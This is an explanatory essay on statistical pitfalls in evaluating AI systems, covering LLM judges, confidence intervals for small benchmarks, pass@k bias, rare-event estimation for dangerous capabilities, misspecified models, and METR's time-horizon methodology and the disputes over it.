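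For judgments of taste, an AI judge can replace very few human votes. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in 68.34% of 39,716 comparisons. If a model wins half of its comparisons and the judge's errors are equally common in both directions, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and human votes (ρ²) is 0.13. Adding unlimited AI judgments then improves the estimate about as much as collecting 16% more human votes. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which in its simulations made the human sample as informative as one about 1.5 times as large.

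Without human labels, a judge can reverse the ranking of systems that are better than it is. Suppose a judge marks answers to yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own, and two systems are right wherever the judge is right. The better system also answers more of the questions the judge gets wrong correctly, and the judge marks each of those answers as an error. Dorner and colleagues prove that the judge then ranks such systems in exactly the reverse order, and adding questions only makes the wrong order more certain.

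### When more judged items made predictions worse

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tested whether AI judges could get more information out of items that had become too easy. The researchers gave judges only transcripts in which a model had solved the item, and used the verdicts to predict the model's ability on harder items that the judges never saw. They converted verdicts into ability estimates using older models of known ability. Pairwise judging worked best, with a mean squared error of 0.26 over 16 models in four fields, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones.

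Judging more items improved the predictions in many cases, but in at least two it increased the error, which did not come back down. One was pairwise judging of mathematics for models from early 2026, where the final error was 0.57, compared with 0.41 for the baseline. The other was the scoring of single science transcripts for models from early 2025. The researchers suggest that the judges' systematic errors reinforced each other as verdicts accumulated.

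A fixed distortion can't fully explain this, because the mean squared error of a plain average, d² + σ²/n, never rises as items are added, so the distortion must have grown. One possible reason is that a prediction stays close to the average of the older models when it rests on a few noisy verdicts, but moves further away as consistent verdicts accumulate, which increases the error if those verdicts are wrong.

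Verdicts can be consistent for a poor reason. In one example from the study, two models had both answered a physics question correctly, and the judge preferred the longer derivation regardless of which answer came first, although that derivation contained a false statement. The judge gave the model credit for rigor and did not mention the mistake.

The largest errors were for the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. In mathematics, judges from late 2024 underestimated the five reasoning models of early 2025 by 2.1 to 3.0 units of ability. The mean squared error was 6.20 for these models and 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning from the judges lowered the error only to 3.37. Averaging the predictions of three judges usually made little difference, but for mathematics in early 2025 it lowered the error over all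 eight models from 3.97 to 2.75. This was below the baseline's 3.41 but still large, and all three judges predated reasoning models.

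## Outcomes that are not Gaussian

Test results rarely follow a bell curve, whether a judge or an answer key marks them. Pass/fail results are all zeros and ones, and the times and costs of long tasks often include a few very large values. An evaluator concerned about this can check three things separately: whether the average is still unbiased, whether another estimator would be more precise, and whether the usual error bar is right.

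The average is an unbiased estimate of the mean whenever the mean exists. If the observations are independent with finite variance σ², the variance of their average is σ²/n, whatever the shape of their distribution. So the shape matters only for the other two questions, and for estimates that are not plain averages, such as the chance of at least one success in several tries.

### When another rule beats the average

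Suppose each score is a common value μ plus noise w, whose density f and variance σ² do not depend on μ. Among all noise distributions with this variance, the Gaussian has the largest Cramér-Rao bound. *The Gaussian Data Assumption Leads to the Largest Cramér-Rao Bound* (Stoica and Babu, 2011) gives a simple proof of this result, which some regard as a "folk theorem". *Gaussian Assumption* (Park, Serpedin and Qaraqe, 2012) extends it to correlated noise.

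For a single score, their argument compares two slopes of the log-likelihood. The actual slope is s = −f′(w)/f(w), and Gaussian noise with the same variance would have the slope w/σ². Integration by parts shows that w × s averages to 1 for any smooth density. The average squared gap between the two slopes is therefore

E[(s − w/σ²)²] = I − 2/σ² + 1/σ² = I − 1/σ²

where I is the Fisher information. An average of squares can't be negative, so I is at least 1/σ², and it equals 1/σ² only if the noise is Gaussian. An analyst who knows that the noise has another shape may be able to use the extra information.

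Laplace noise has a sharp peak and long tails, with density e^(−|w|/b)/(2b) and variance 2b². The slope of its log density is always 1/b or −1/b, so each score has information 1/b² and the variance bound for n scores is b²/n. The variance of the average is 2b²/n, twice the bound. The maximum likelihood estimate is the value with the smallest sum of absolute gaps from the data, which is the median, and its variance approaches b²/n in large samples. With 200 scores and a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is 0.71 points for the average and about 0.50 for the median.

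Pass/fail results offer no such gain because their average already reaches the bound. Their median is useless, since a system that passes 60% of items has a median result of "pass". The median is also the wrong choice for skewed scores if the evaluator wants their mean, because it estimates a different quantity.

The average can lose more precision when the noise has heavier tails. McPhee and Tourneret's *Misspecified Parameter Estimation for Heavy-tailed Noise Models* examines what happens when analysts assume Gaussian noise but the noise follows a Student's t distribution, whose tails get heavier as its degrees of freedom fall. The average's variance is 1.25 times the Cramér-Rao bound at five degrees of freedom and twice the bound at three. At two or fewer, the variance is not finite. Error bars become unreliable sooner as the tails get heavier. At five degrees of freedom, the estimate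 of the noise variance already has four times the sampling variance that the Gaussian formula gives.

If observations don't have a finite variance, their average may never converge. Cauchy noise is the standard example. The average of a million Cauchy observations is exactly as spread out as a single observation, though the median still converges at the usual rate. Scores between 0 and 1 avoid this problem because their variance is at most 0.25, but ratios can have it if the denominator may fall close to zero, as when an evaluator divides one model's gain over a baseline by another model's small and noisy gain.

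### Error bars on small benchmarks

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations with a finite variance is approximately Gaussian, even if the observations themselves are not. Thirty observations may be too few for this approximation to be accurate.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* tested this with 80,000 simulated pass/fail benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. For each size, the researchers drew 100 true accuracies evenly from 0 to 1 and simulated 200 benchmarks at each. Both the usual intervals and bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, contained the true accuracy less often than they should have.

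Much of the shortfall comes from perfect and zero scores. If a model passes every question or none, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point. When all accuracies are equally likely, so are all possible scores. A three-question test has four possible scores, and two of them are zero and perfect, so a "95%" interval contains the true accuracy at most half the time. With ten questions, it does so about 77% of the time.

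The paper recommends two alternatives for a single model's accuracy. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate p̂, with the standard error calculated from p instead of p̂. Solving for p gives, with z = 1.96,

(p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

The other is a Bayesian interval, which starts from the assumption that all accuracies are equally likely. After S passes on n questions, the interval is the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S) distribution.

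The next table gives the chance, calculated from the binomial distribution, that each kind of 95% interval contains the true accuracy.

| True accuracy | Items | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 94% | 96% |
| 60% | 100 | 95% | 95% |
| 95% | 30 | 78% | 94% |
| 95% | 100 | 88% | 97% |

For a system of middling accuracy, the usual interval is already fine with 30 items. It is less reliable when accuracy is near 100%, where frontier models often score on older tests, or near 0%, where weak models score on new ones. Wilson intervals can also fall short of 95% coverage, but by less. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* found their lowest coverage, 89%, with 11 items and a true accuracy of 95%. The Clopper-Pearson interval almost always has at least 95% coverage, but it is wider than necessary.

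*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, which reports later simulations, also recommends Wilson intervals for a single model's pass/fail results on fewer than 100 items, and it strongly advises against bootstrap intervals at that size. For graded scores, it recommends a method that works on the log-odds scale. For the difference between two models on the same pass/fail items, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* recommends a Bayesian interval, but in the later simulations an older and much faster formula, by Bonett and Price, had better worst-case coverage.

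A better formula for pass/fail results doesn't help if the results are not independent. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), repeated trials shared a prompt and a game. Intervals that accounted for this grouping were a median of 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals for individual models, and 7.6 times as wide for the pooled models.

### No successes in 300 tries

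An evaluator who sees no successes can still put an upper limit on the success rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. With n = 300 and p = 1%, that chance is 4.9%. So 300 failures in a row rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, but a rate of 0.5% would produce them 22% of the time. In general, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n.

The tries must be independent draws from whatever the claim is about. Suppose the 300 failures come from 30 items with ten runs each, and the system either always or never solves an item. The evaluator then has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit for generalized accuracy is 9.5%. In *Not the Same Protector* (2026), which tested how models intervene to protect a user, several behaviors appeared in none of 30 runs, giving Wilson intervals that extend to 11.4%. All the runs used one scenario,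 so the paper warns against applying even these intervals to other scenarios.

Estimating the rate of a rare event is much harder than putting an upper bound on it. The relative standard error of an observed rate is about 1/√(number of occurrences), so an error of 10% takes around 100 occurrences. For an event that happens once in 100,000 tries, this means about ten million tries, and even rarer failures matter when a system has a billion users. *SCARCE* (2026) uses the ten-million figure to motivate other methods.

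### Time, cost and money

Suppose two agents complete the same five tasks. Agent A's costs are $1, $2, $4, $8 and $85, and agent B's are $5, $6, $7, $8 and $9.

| Summary | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $20.00 | $7.00 |
| Median | $4.00 | $7.00 |
| Log-mean, converted back to dollars | $5.59 | $6.85 |

B is cheaper by the mean, but A is cheaper by the median and the log-mean. A company that will run thousands of such tasks should look at the mean, because the mean times the number of tasks is the total bill. The median describes a typical task. The log-mean describes the ratio between the two costs on each task. B cost 5, 3, 1.75, 1 and 0.11 times as much as A, and the average of these ratios on a log scale is a factor of about 1.2. More data would make each summary more precise, but it wouldn't make them converge.

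Some of these summaries don't work for certain outcomes. If an agent earns $1,000 on 2% of jobs and nothing on the rest, its mean earnings are $20 per job, its median is zero, and its log-mean doesn't exist because zero has no logarithm. In a test of 50 jobs, the agent has a 36% chance of earning nothing, in which case the usual interval for its mean earnings would be $0 ± $0. When a time limit cuts off some runs, the mean completion time depends on how long those runs would have taken, but the evaluator can still find the median as long as more than half of the runs finish.

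If the evaluator does want the mean, modeling the skew can make her estimate more precise. Suppose that the logarithms of the costs are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.5. With 100 tasks, the plain average has a relative standard error of 29%. Estimating the mean from the mean and variance of the logarithms reduces that error to about 22%. This gain depends on the logarithms being Gaussian, an assumption that the plain average does not require.

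Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that success rates alone give an incomplete picture of a model's practical abilities and proposes reporting a cost measure beside them. If independent attempts cost c each on average and succeed with probability p, the expected cost of one success is c/p. An agent that succeeds half the time at $10 per attempt costs an average of $20 per success, while one that succeeds 20% of the time at $1 per attempt costs $5. But the estimate of c/p is infinite if no attempt succeeds, which has an 11% chance of happening in ten attempts when the true success rate is 20%.

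### At least one success in several tries

Plugging an observed rate into any curved formula can cause bias, even if the rate itself is unbiased. The best-known case is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds. Since k already stands for the number of runs here, let m be the number of attempts in the metric. For an item with success probability p, the chance is

1 − (1 − p)^m

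If a model has probability p = 0.2 of succeeding on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in m = 5 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^m = 0.67. An evaluator who doesn't know p might make five runs and put the observed success rate into this formula. About a third of the time, no run succeeds and the estimate is 0. One success gives 0.67, and two give 0.92. The average estimate over all possible results is 0.52, which is too low because the curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the estimate less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

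More runs do fix this bias, unlike the distortions of a bad prompt or a strict judge:

| Runs per item | Average plug-in estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.52 | −0.15 |
| 10 | 0.59 | −0.08 |
| 20 | 0.63 | −0.04 |
| 50 | 0.66 | −0.02 |

More items don't. With 1,000 such items and five runs each, the benchmark average would be very precise and still close to 0.52.

An unbiased estimate also exists. If c of the k runs succeed, it is

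1 − C(k − c, m)/C(k, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that m runs picked at random from the k are all failures. Any m of the runs are themselves m independent attempts, so this fraction has the expected value (1 − p)^m. With ten runs and two successes, the estimate for m = 5 is 0.78, compared with 0.67 from the plug-in formula.

An unbiased estimate of the probability of at least one pass in m attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^m, needs at least m runs (k ≥ m), as Walder and Karkhanis (2025) show in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*. This is because the expected value of anything calculated from k pass/fail runs is a polynomial in p of degree at most k, while 1 − (1 − p)^m has degree m.

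The opposite metric is the chance that all m attempts succeed. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes it as a test of whether success is consistently reproducible. The plug-in estimate of this chance is too high on average. A system that succeeds 80% of the time has a 33% chance of five successes in a row, but the plug-in estimate from five runs averages 48%.

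Another mistake is to put the benchmark's overall accuracy into the formula instead of working item by item. Milletarì and Kundu give an example in which an agent solves three quarters of the tasks with probability 0.2 and the rest with probability 0.8, for an overall accuracy of 35%. The chance of at least one success in five attempts on a random task is 75%, but using the overall accuracy gives 1 − 0.65⁵, or 88%. Neither more runs nor more items would remove this error, because it comes from ignoring the differences between tasks.

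Evaluators sometimes want m to be larger than the number of runs they have, and they must then assume something about how success probabilities vary across items. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) is an early example of this approach. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fit a mixture of Beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the numbers of successes. They tested the method on 104 model-benchmark combinations with 80 runs per task, using only five of the runs to estimate two metrics for 60 attempts. One was the chance that all 60 succeed. The other was the chance of at least one success, averaged over every number of attempts up to 60.

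| Tasks | Average error, plug-in | Average error, Beta mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, first collection | 12.9 points | 4.8 points |
| Competition mathematics, second collection | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |
| Graduate-level questions | 13.7 points | 1.4 points |

The graduate-level benchmark had 3,600 questions and the mathematics benchmarks had between 30 and 53, which probably explains part of the difference. The unbiased formula was more accurate than the mixture in every comparison with enough runs to use it, so Tironi and colleagues recommend the mixture only for longer horizons and for error bars. With 30 tasks and five runs, those error bars spanned 25 to 30 points.

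Picking the best of several noisy results has a similar bias. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) estimated how much a system would gain by choosing the best of several actions separately for each item. The highest measured gain on an item is often the luckiest one. In a simulation where the choice made no real difference, the apparent gain was 0.125 with 80 items and still 0.128 with 1,200. The paper reduces this bias by choosing the action from one set of runs and measuring its gain in another, which lowered the estimate on real data from 0.101 to 0.056.

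### Estimating rare abilities

For dangerous abilities, the success rates that matter may be far too low to measure just by repeating runs. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways around this problem.

The milestone method splits a task into steps, starts the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each step, and multiplies the success rates. If an agent passes each of four steps 10% of the time and so completes the whole task once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who does 400 complete runs would almost certainly see no success, and the relative standard error of the estimated success rate is 500%. With 100 runs at each step instead, the relative standard error is about 64%.

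In the expert best-of-N method, the agent proposes several next actions at each point, and an expert picks the first one that looks like progress. Choosing the action in position i multiplies the estimated success probability by 1/(i(i + 1)).

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) found in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that both methods reduce variance but add bias. They tested the milestone method on ten tasks that agents could solve often enough to check its estimates, with 100 complete runs per task and 100 runs per milestone. When a run counted as a success only if it passed every milestone in order, the measured success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on one task. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the method's estimates were consistently too low because agents had reached the answer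 by routes that the milestones left out. More runs per milestone would have narrowed the intervals without correcting this bias.

The expert method did worse. Its estimates were far too low and barely related to the real success rates. Its multiplier for each step is at most one half, even when nearly every action the agent might take would make progress. After ten such steps, the estimate is at most 1 in 1,024, even if the agent almost always completes the task.

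Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, later reanalyzed one of the DeepMind tasks, on which two Gemini 1.0 models had failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. They calculated how many attempts at single milestones an agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is 10 attempts if the agent keeps its progress after a failure, and at least 169 if every failure sends it back to the start. Both figures assume that the agent has no other route to the goal and never does better in real use than it did from the prepared states, which Højmark and colleagues' results give reason to doubt.

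Højmark and colleagues suggested borrowing from the older field of rare-event simulation, and two papers do so for language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses multilevel splitting, which also breaks a rare event into more likely stages, but it defines those stages by the model's internal activations. Multilevel splitting gave fewer estimates of exactly zero than ordinary sampling. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses importance sampling, in which the evaluator samples from an altered model that fails more often, then weights each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

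These weights keep the estimate unbiased, but it is reliable only if the altered model produces every important kind of failure more often. Suppose the original model fails once in 100,000 tries. The altered model makes 80% of these failures 10,000 times as common and leaves the other 20% as rare as before. In 1,000 samples, the evaluator will typically see about 80 failures and estimate a rate of 0.8 in 100,000, slightly below the true rate. In about one in 500 such experiments, one of the rare failures appears with a weight of 1, and the estimate jumps to roughly 100 times the true rate.

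## Fitting the wrong model to the results

Many of the estimates discussed so far depend on a statistical model, such as an item response curve for ability or a mixture of Beta distributions for success over many attempts. No such model is exactly right. With enough data, an analyst who fits a wrong model by maximum likelihood gets nearly the same answer every time, but it may not be the quantity she wanted.

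### The pseudo-true value

Let g(x) be the true probability of a result x, and let f(x; θ) be its probability under the assumed model when the unknown quantity is θ. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two is

D(θ) = E[ln g(x) − ln f(x; θ)]

where the average is over results that follow g. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If a system truly passes 62.5% of items and the model predicts 50%, the divergence is 0.625 × ln(0.625/0.5) + 0.375 × ln(0.375/0.5), or 0.032.

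Only the second term depends on θ, so the θ that minimizes the divergence also maximizes the expected log-likelihood. As data accumulate, the log-likelihood per observation approaches its expected value, and the maximum-likelihood estimate approaches that same θ, which statisticians call the pseudo-true value, θ*. If the model is right, θ* equals the true value.

Fortunati and colleagues trace the theory to Peter Huber, who proved in 1967 that maximum likelihood estimates converge even when the model is wrong, and that their errors become approximately Gaussian. Hirotugu Akaike pointed out the link to the Kullback-Leibler divergence in 1972, and Halbert White developed these ideas in the early 1980s. In 1986, Quang Vuong extended the Cramér-Rao bound to wrong models.

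Vuong's bound needs two quantities, both averaged over the true distribution at θ*. A is the downward curvature of the log-likelihood of one observation, and B is the square of its slope. If the model is right, both equal the Fisher information. Otherwise they can differ, and for n independent observations and one unknown, the misspecified Cramér-Rao bound is

Var(θ̂) ≥ B/(nA²)

The variance of the maximum likelihood estimate approaches this bound as n grows, but the bound covers only the estimate's spread around θ*. In large samples, the mean squared error around the true value θ is therefore about (θ* − θ)² + B/(nA²), and more data reduce only the second term.

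The earlier pooling mistake, in which an evaluator treats five runs on each of 200 items as 1,000 independent results, shows why B is needed. If each item with its five runs counts as one observation, A under the pooled model is 5/0.24 = 20.8. The true variance of an item's average is 0.192, so B is 25 × 0.192/0.24² = 83.3. The ordinary variance formula, 1/(nA), gives a standard error of 1.55 points, while B/(nA²) gives the correct 3.10. The pooled model's pseudo-true value, 60%, is still correct, so only the error bar is wrong.

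Even so, an estimator that is right on average can sometimes beat the bound. *Revisiting the Misspecified Cramér-Rao Bound* (Khatib, Harel and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which an analyst assumes that several Gaussian measurements are equally precise, although the first has a different variance. Suppose there are five measurements, the first with a variance of 0.01 and the others with a variance of 1. Maximum likelihood under the assumed model gives the plain average, whose variance is 4.01/5² = 0.16, the same as the bound. The first measurement alone is also right on average, and its variance is only 0.01. So the bound describes what the analyst can expect from maximum likelihood under her model, but someone with a better model may do much better.

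### A curve that ignores guessing

Suppose a system has ability 0 and takes a multiple-choice test with four options per item. When it doesn't know an answer, it guesses correctly 25% of the time. On items of difficulty 0, it knows half the answers, so it passes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 62.5% of them. The analyst fits the logistic item response curve with a discrimination of 1 and no allowance for guessing. On that curve, a pass rate of 62.5% corresponds to an ability of ln(0.625/0.375) = 0.51.

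| Difficulty of the items | Pass rate | Ability estimate converges to | Standard error, 200 items | Standard error, 20,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 91.1% | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 0 | 62.5% | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 33.9% | 1.33 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 26.3% | 2.97 | 0.16 | 0.016 |

The true ability is 0 in every row. When all items have the same difficulty, the wrong curve can match the pass rate exactly, so A equals B. The standard error then correctly measures the spread of the estimates, but they are centered on the wrong value.

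If the analyst starts with 200 items of difficulty 0 and adds 200 of difficulty 2, the standard error falls from 0.15 to 0.12, but the estimate converges to 0.91 instead of 0.51. The harder items do let her notice the problem. The fitted curve now predicts pass rates of 71% and 25% on the two sets, while the system passes 62.5% and 34%. Each gap is about 2.6 standard errors.

Comparing systems doesn't cancel the error, because the error isn't the same for every system. A system of ability 2 that guesses in the same way would get an ability estimate of 2.32 on the items of difficulty 0 and 2.51 on those of difficulty 2. The true gap of 2 between the two systems would appear to be 1.81 on the easier items and 1.18 on the harder ones.

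Adding a guessing rate of 25% to the curve centers the estimate on 0. The standard error for 200 items is then 0.18 at difficulty 0 and 0.43 at difficulty 2. The error is larger at difficulty 2 because the system mostly guesses on those items, so its answers provide little information about its ability. The simpler curve understated that error as 0.15.

### When every item brings its own unknown

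Maximum likelihood can also converge to a wrong value when the model is right, if the number of unknowns grows with the data. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described this problem in 1948. Suppose an evaluator runs each partial-credit item twice to estimate the run-noise variance σ_ε², assumed to be the same for all items. Each item has its own unknown mean, which she estimates by averaging its two scores. The squared deviations from that average have an expected sum of σ_ε² per item, but maximum likelihood divides the sum by 2, so the estimate converges to half the true variance. Adding items doesn't reduce this error, because each brings another unknown mean, but adding runs per item does. With eight runs per item, the estimate converges to a value 12.5% too low.

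The same thing can happen when an analyst estimates model abilities and item difficulties together. Suppose model A is 1 logit more able than model B, both attempt every item once, and each item has its own free difficulty.

1. If both models pass an item or both fail it, the fit can explain the result with an extremely low or high difficulty, so the item provides no information about the gap.
2. If only one passes, the best-fitting difficulty is halfway between the two estimated abilities. With an estimated gap of G, the fitted probability that A passes such an item is 1/(1 + e^(−G/2)).
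3. In truth, A is the one that passes on 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 73% of these items. The fit matches that share when G/2 = 1, so the estimated gap converges to 2 logits, twice the true value.

In this case the analyst can avoid the bias by using only the items that one model passed and the other failed. On those items, the chance that A is the one that passed depends on the gap but not on the item's difficulty, so estimating the gap from that chance by maximum likelihood gives 1. The bias is small when many models attempt each item. As a rule of thumb, the estimated gaps with J models are too large by a factor of about J/(J − 1), or roughly 5% with 22 models.

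Mixed models also avoid the problem, because they estimate only the mean and spread of the difficulties, however many items the analyst adds. Alternatively, the analyst can replace each unknown difficulty with something measured outside the test, such as the time people need for the task.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, uses human time in this way. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled people's working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. (How long the model itself takes doesn't matter.) In early 2026 METR's suite had about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research, grouped into about 80 families of similar tasks. Each model typically attempted each task eight times. For every model separately, METR fits the curve

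P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and a is the slope. This is the two-parameter item response model with ln t as the difficulty. Tasks from large families get less weight. The same curve gives horizons for other success rates, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/a).

According to METR's March 2026 analysis of its modeling assumptions, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of just under 12 hours. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.59. This curve is so shallow that doubling the task length from 12 hours to 24 lowers the success rate only from 50% to 40%. A modest error in the success rate therefore produces a large error in the horizon. If the model had passed 60% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, the same slope would have put its 50% horizon at nearly 24 hours.

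METR computes its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts within each task, and refits the curve to that sample. METR repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the horizons as the interval. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main developers, wrote for METR in January 2026 that he did not know whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

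*You're gonna need a bigger boat* objects that intervals this wide can't separate models that clearly differ. For example, the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later, overlap substantially. But overlap is a weak test of whether the models differ, because both attempted the same tasks, which Kwa notes makes errors in comparisons somewhat smaller. He agrees that it makes little sense to ask whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

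More tasks narrow the interval. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, with the number of tasks of 8 hours or more rising from 14 to 31, the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The estimates also changed. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time of the longest horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the new suite measures a slightly different quantity, much as the harder items did in the guessing example.

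### What the interval leaves out

The bootstrap accounts for uncertainty from the choice of tasks and from noise between runs. It takes the curve and the human completion times as given. METR's March analysis examined both of these assumptions. The sizes in the table apply to recent models' 50% horizons.

| Source of error | Estimated size | More attempts | More tasks | Other remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
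| Choice of tasks | often a factor of 2 either way | little help | yes | none needed |
| Shape of the curve | other curves give up to 35% less | no | only by showing which curve fits | a different curve |
| Noise in human times | correcting for it might give 30% less, but anywhere from 0 to 60% less is possible | no | not if their times are as noisy | better human times |
| Equally long tasks that differ in difficulty | unclear | no | not by itself | a model with separate task difficulties |

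Repeating a task adds little information because a model's attempts at it usually all end the same way. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that when one model attempted one task several times, the attempts all passed or all failed in 83% of cases. That figure would have been about 60% if the fitted curve were right and attempts were independent.

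METR found an error in its own fitting procedure. Until March 2026, the procedure penalized steep slopes, which flattened every curve. This raised the 50% horizon for strong models, and removing the penalty lowered recent results by up to 20%. The penalty also tended to make 50% horizons too low for weak models and 80% horizons too low in general. More attempts would not have exposed the penalty, because it was part of the analysis.

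The shape of the curve matters because models occasionally fail very easy tasks. If the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success on a task, one failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as a failure on a task with even odds. Maximum-likelihood fitting therefore produces a flatter curve, which shifts the horizon for long tasks. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

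METR then tried about ten other fits. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. METR compared the fits by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the model's results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each one adds more error from noise than it removes by fitting each model more closely.

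A few tasks can also change the estimate substantially. Excluding the public tasks, about 15% of the total, lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did well on five public research-engineering tasks. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how sensitive the estimate is to a few tasks. Contamination could also cause such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the model also does well on similar tasks elsewhere.

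The human times are the least certain part of METR's analysis. METR uses the geometric mean of people's times for tasks that people completed, and a researcher's estimate for the rest. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks have measured times. About 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of the true time, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are probably too long on average, because a task is more likely to end up at the top of the list if its time was overestimated. This raises the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

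To estimate this effect, METR added further noise to the human times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. But the effect of doubling the noise ranged across simulations from no change to a 150% increase, so the correction is only a rough guide. Capping all task lengths at 8 hours lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%. Adding tasks with equally noisy times would make the horizon more precise but would not remove this bias.

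Measuring horizons at high success rates requires even better data. Kwa estimates that a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could pass more than 98%, and the fit would put every model's 99% horizon at zero.

### Disputes over the curve

METR's curve treats tasks of equal length as equally hard. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, refitted the data with a Bayesian item response model in which each task's difficulty varies around the value expected for its length. An AI model's 80% horizon can then mean either the length at which it solves a task of average difficulty 80% of the time, or the length at which it solves 80% of randomly chosen tasks.

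A model's chance of passing a task of average difficulty can be far from its overall pass rate on tasks of the same length. Suppose half of the tasks of a given length are 3 logits easier than average and half are 3 logits harder. A model with an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty would pass 99% of the easier tasks and 17% of the harder ones, or 58% overall. If its chance on a task of average difficulty were 50%, its overall pass rate would also be 50%, because the easier and harder tasks would balance.

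Moss argued that METR's 80% horizons described tasks of average difficulty, and that the horizon for randomly chosen tasks was about ten times shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's figure was about 15 minutes and Moss's was 0.8 minutes. METR researchers replied that their curve was closer to the one for randomly chosen tasks, because they fit it to all tasks of each length, easy and hard. Moss conceded that the original description was wrong, but still doubted that METR's curve captured the horizon for randomly chosen tasks.

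A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, instead of ten times shorter. He suggested that Moss's model had treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. Moss agreed that this was plausible and said that the public data, with one time per task, contain too little information to separate the two. The disagreement over 80% horizons therefore depends largely on how much error the human times contain.

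Moss's estimate of the doubling time, 4.3 months, is close to METR's because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. But several growth curves fit the data equally well. Moss's model predicts that the 50% horizon will reach one month in September 2028 if growth is steadily exponential, or in November 2027 if it follows an accelerating quadratic curve.

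Nguyen and Fithian questioned the assumption that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They fitted a flexible curve for that relationship to results from 26 AI models. Their fuller version also gave each task and family a random difficulty. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

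Both versions predicted held-out results better than the straight-line fit on all 12 measures tested. The horizon estimates changed most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some estimates moved outside METR's published intervals. The curves nearly coincided for the strongest models.

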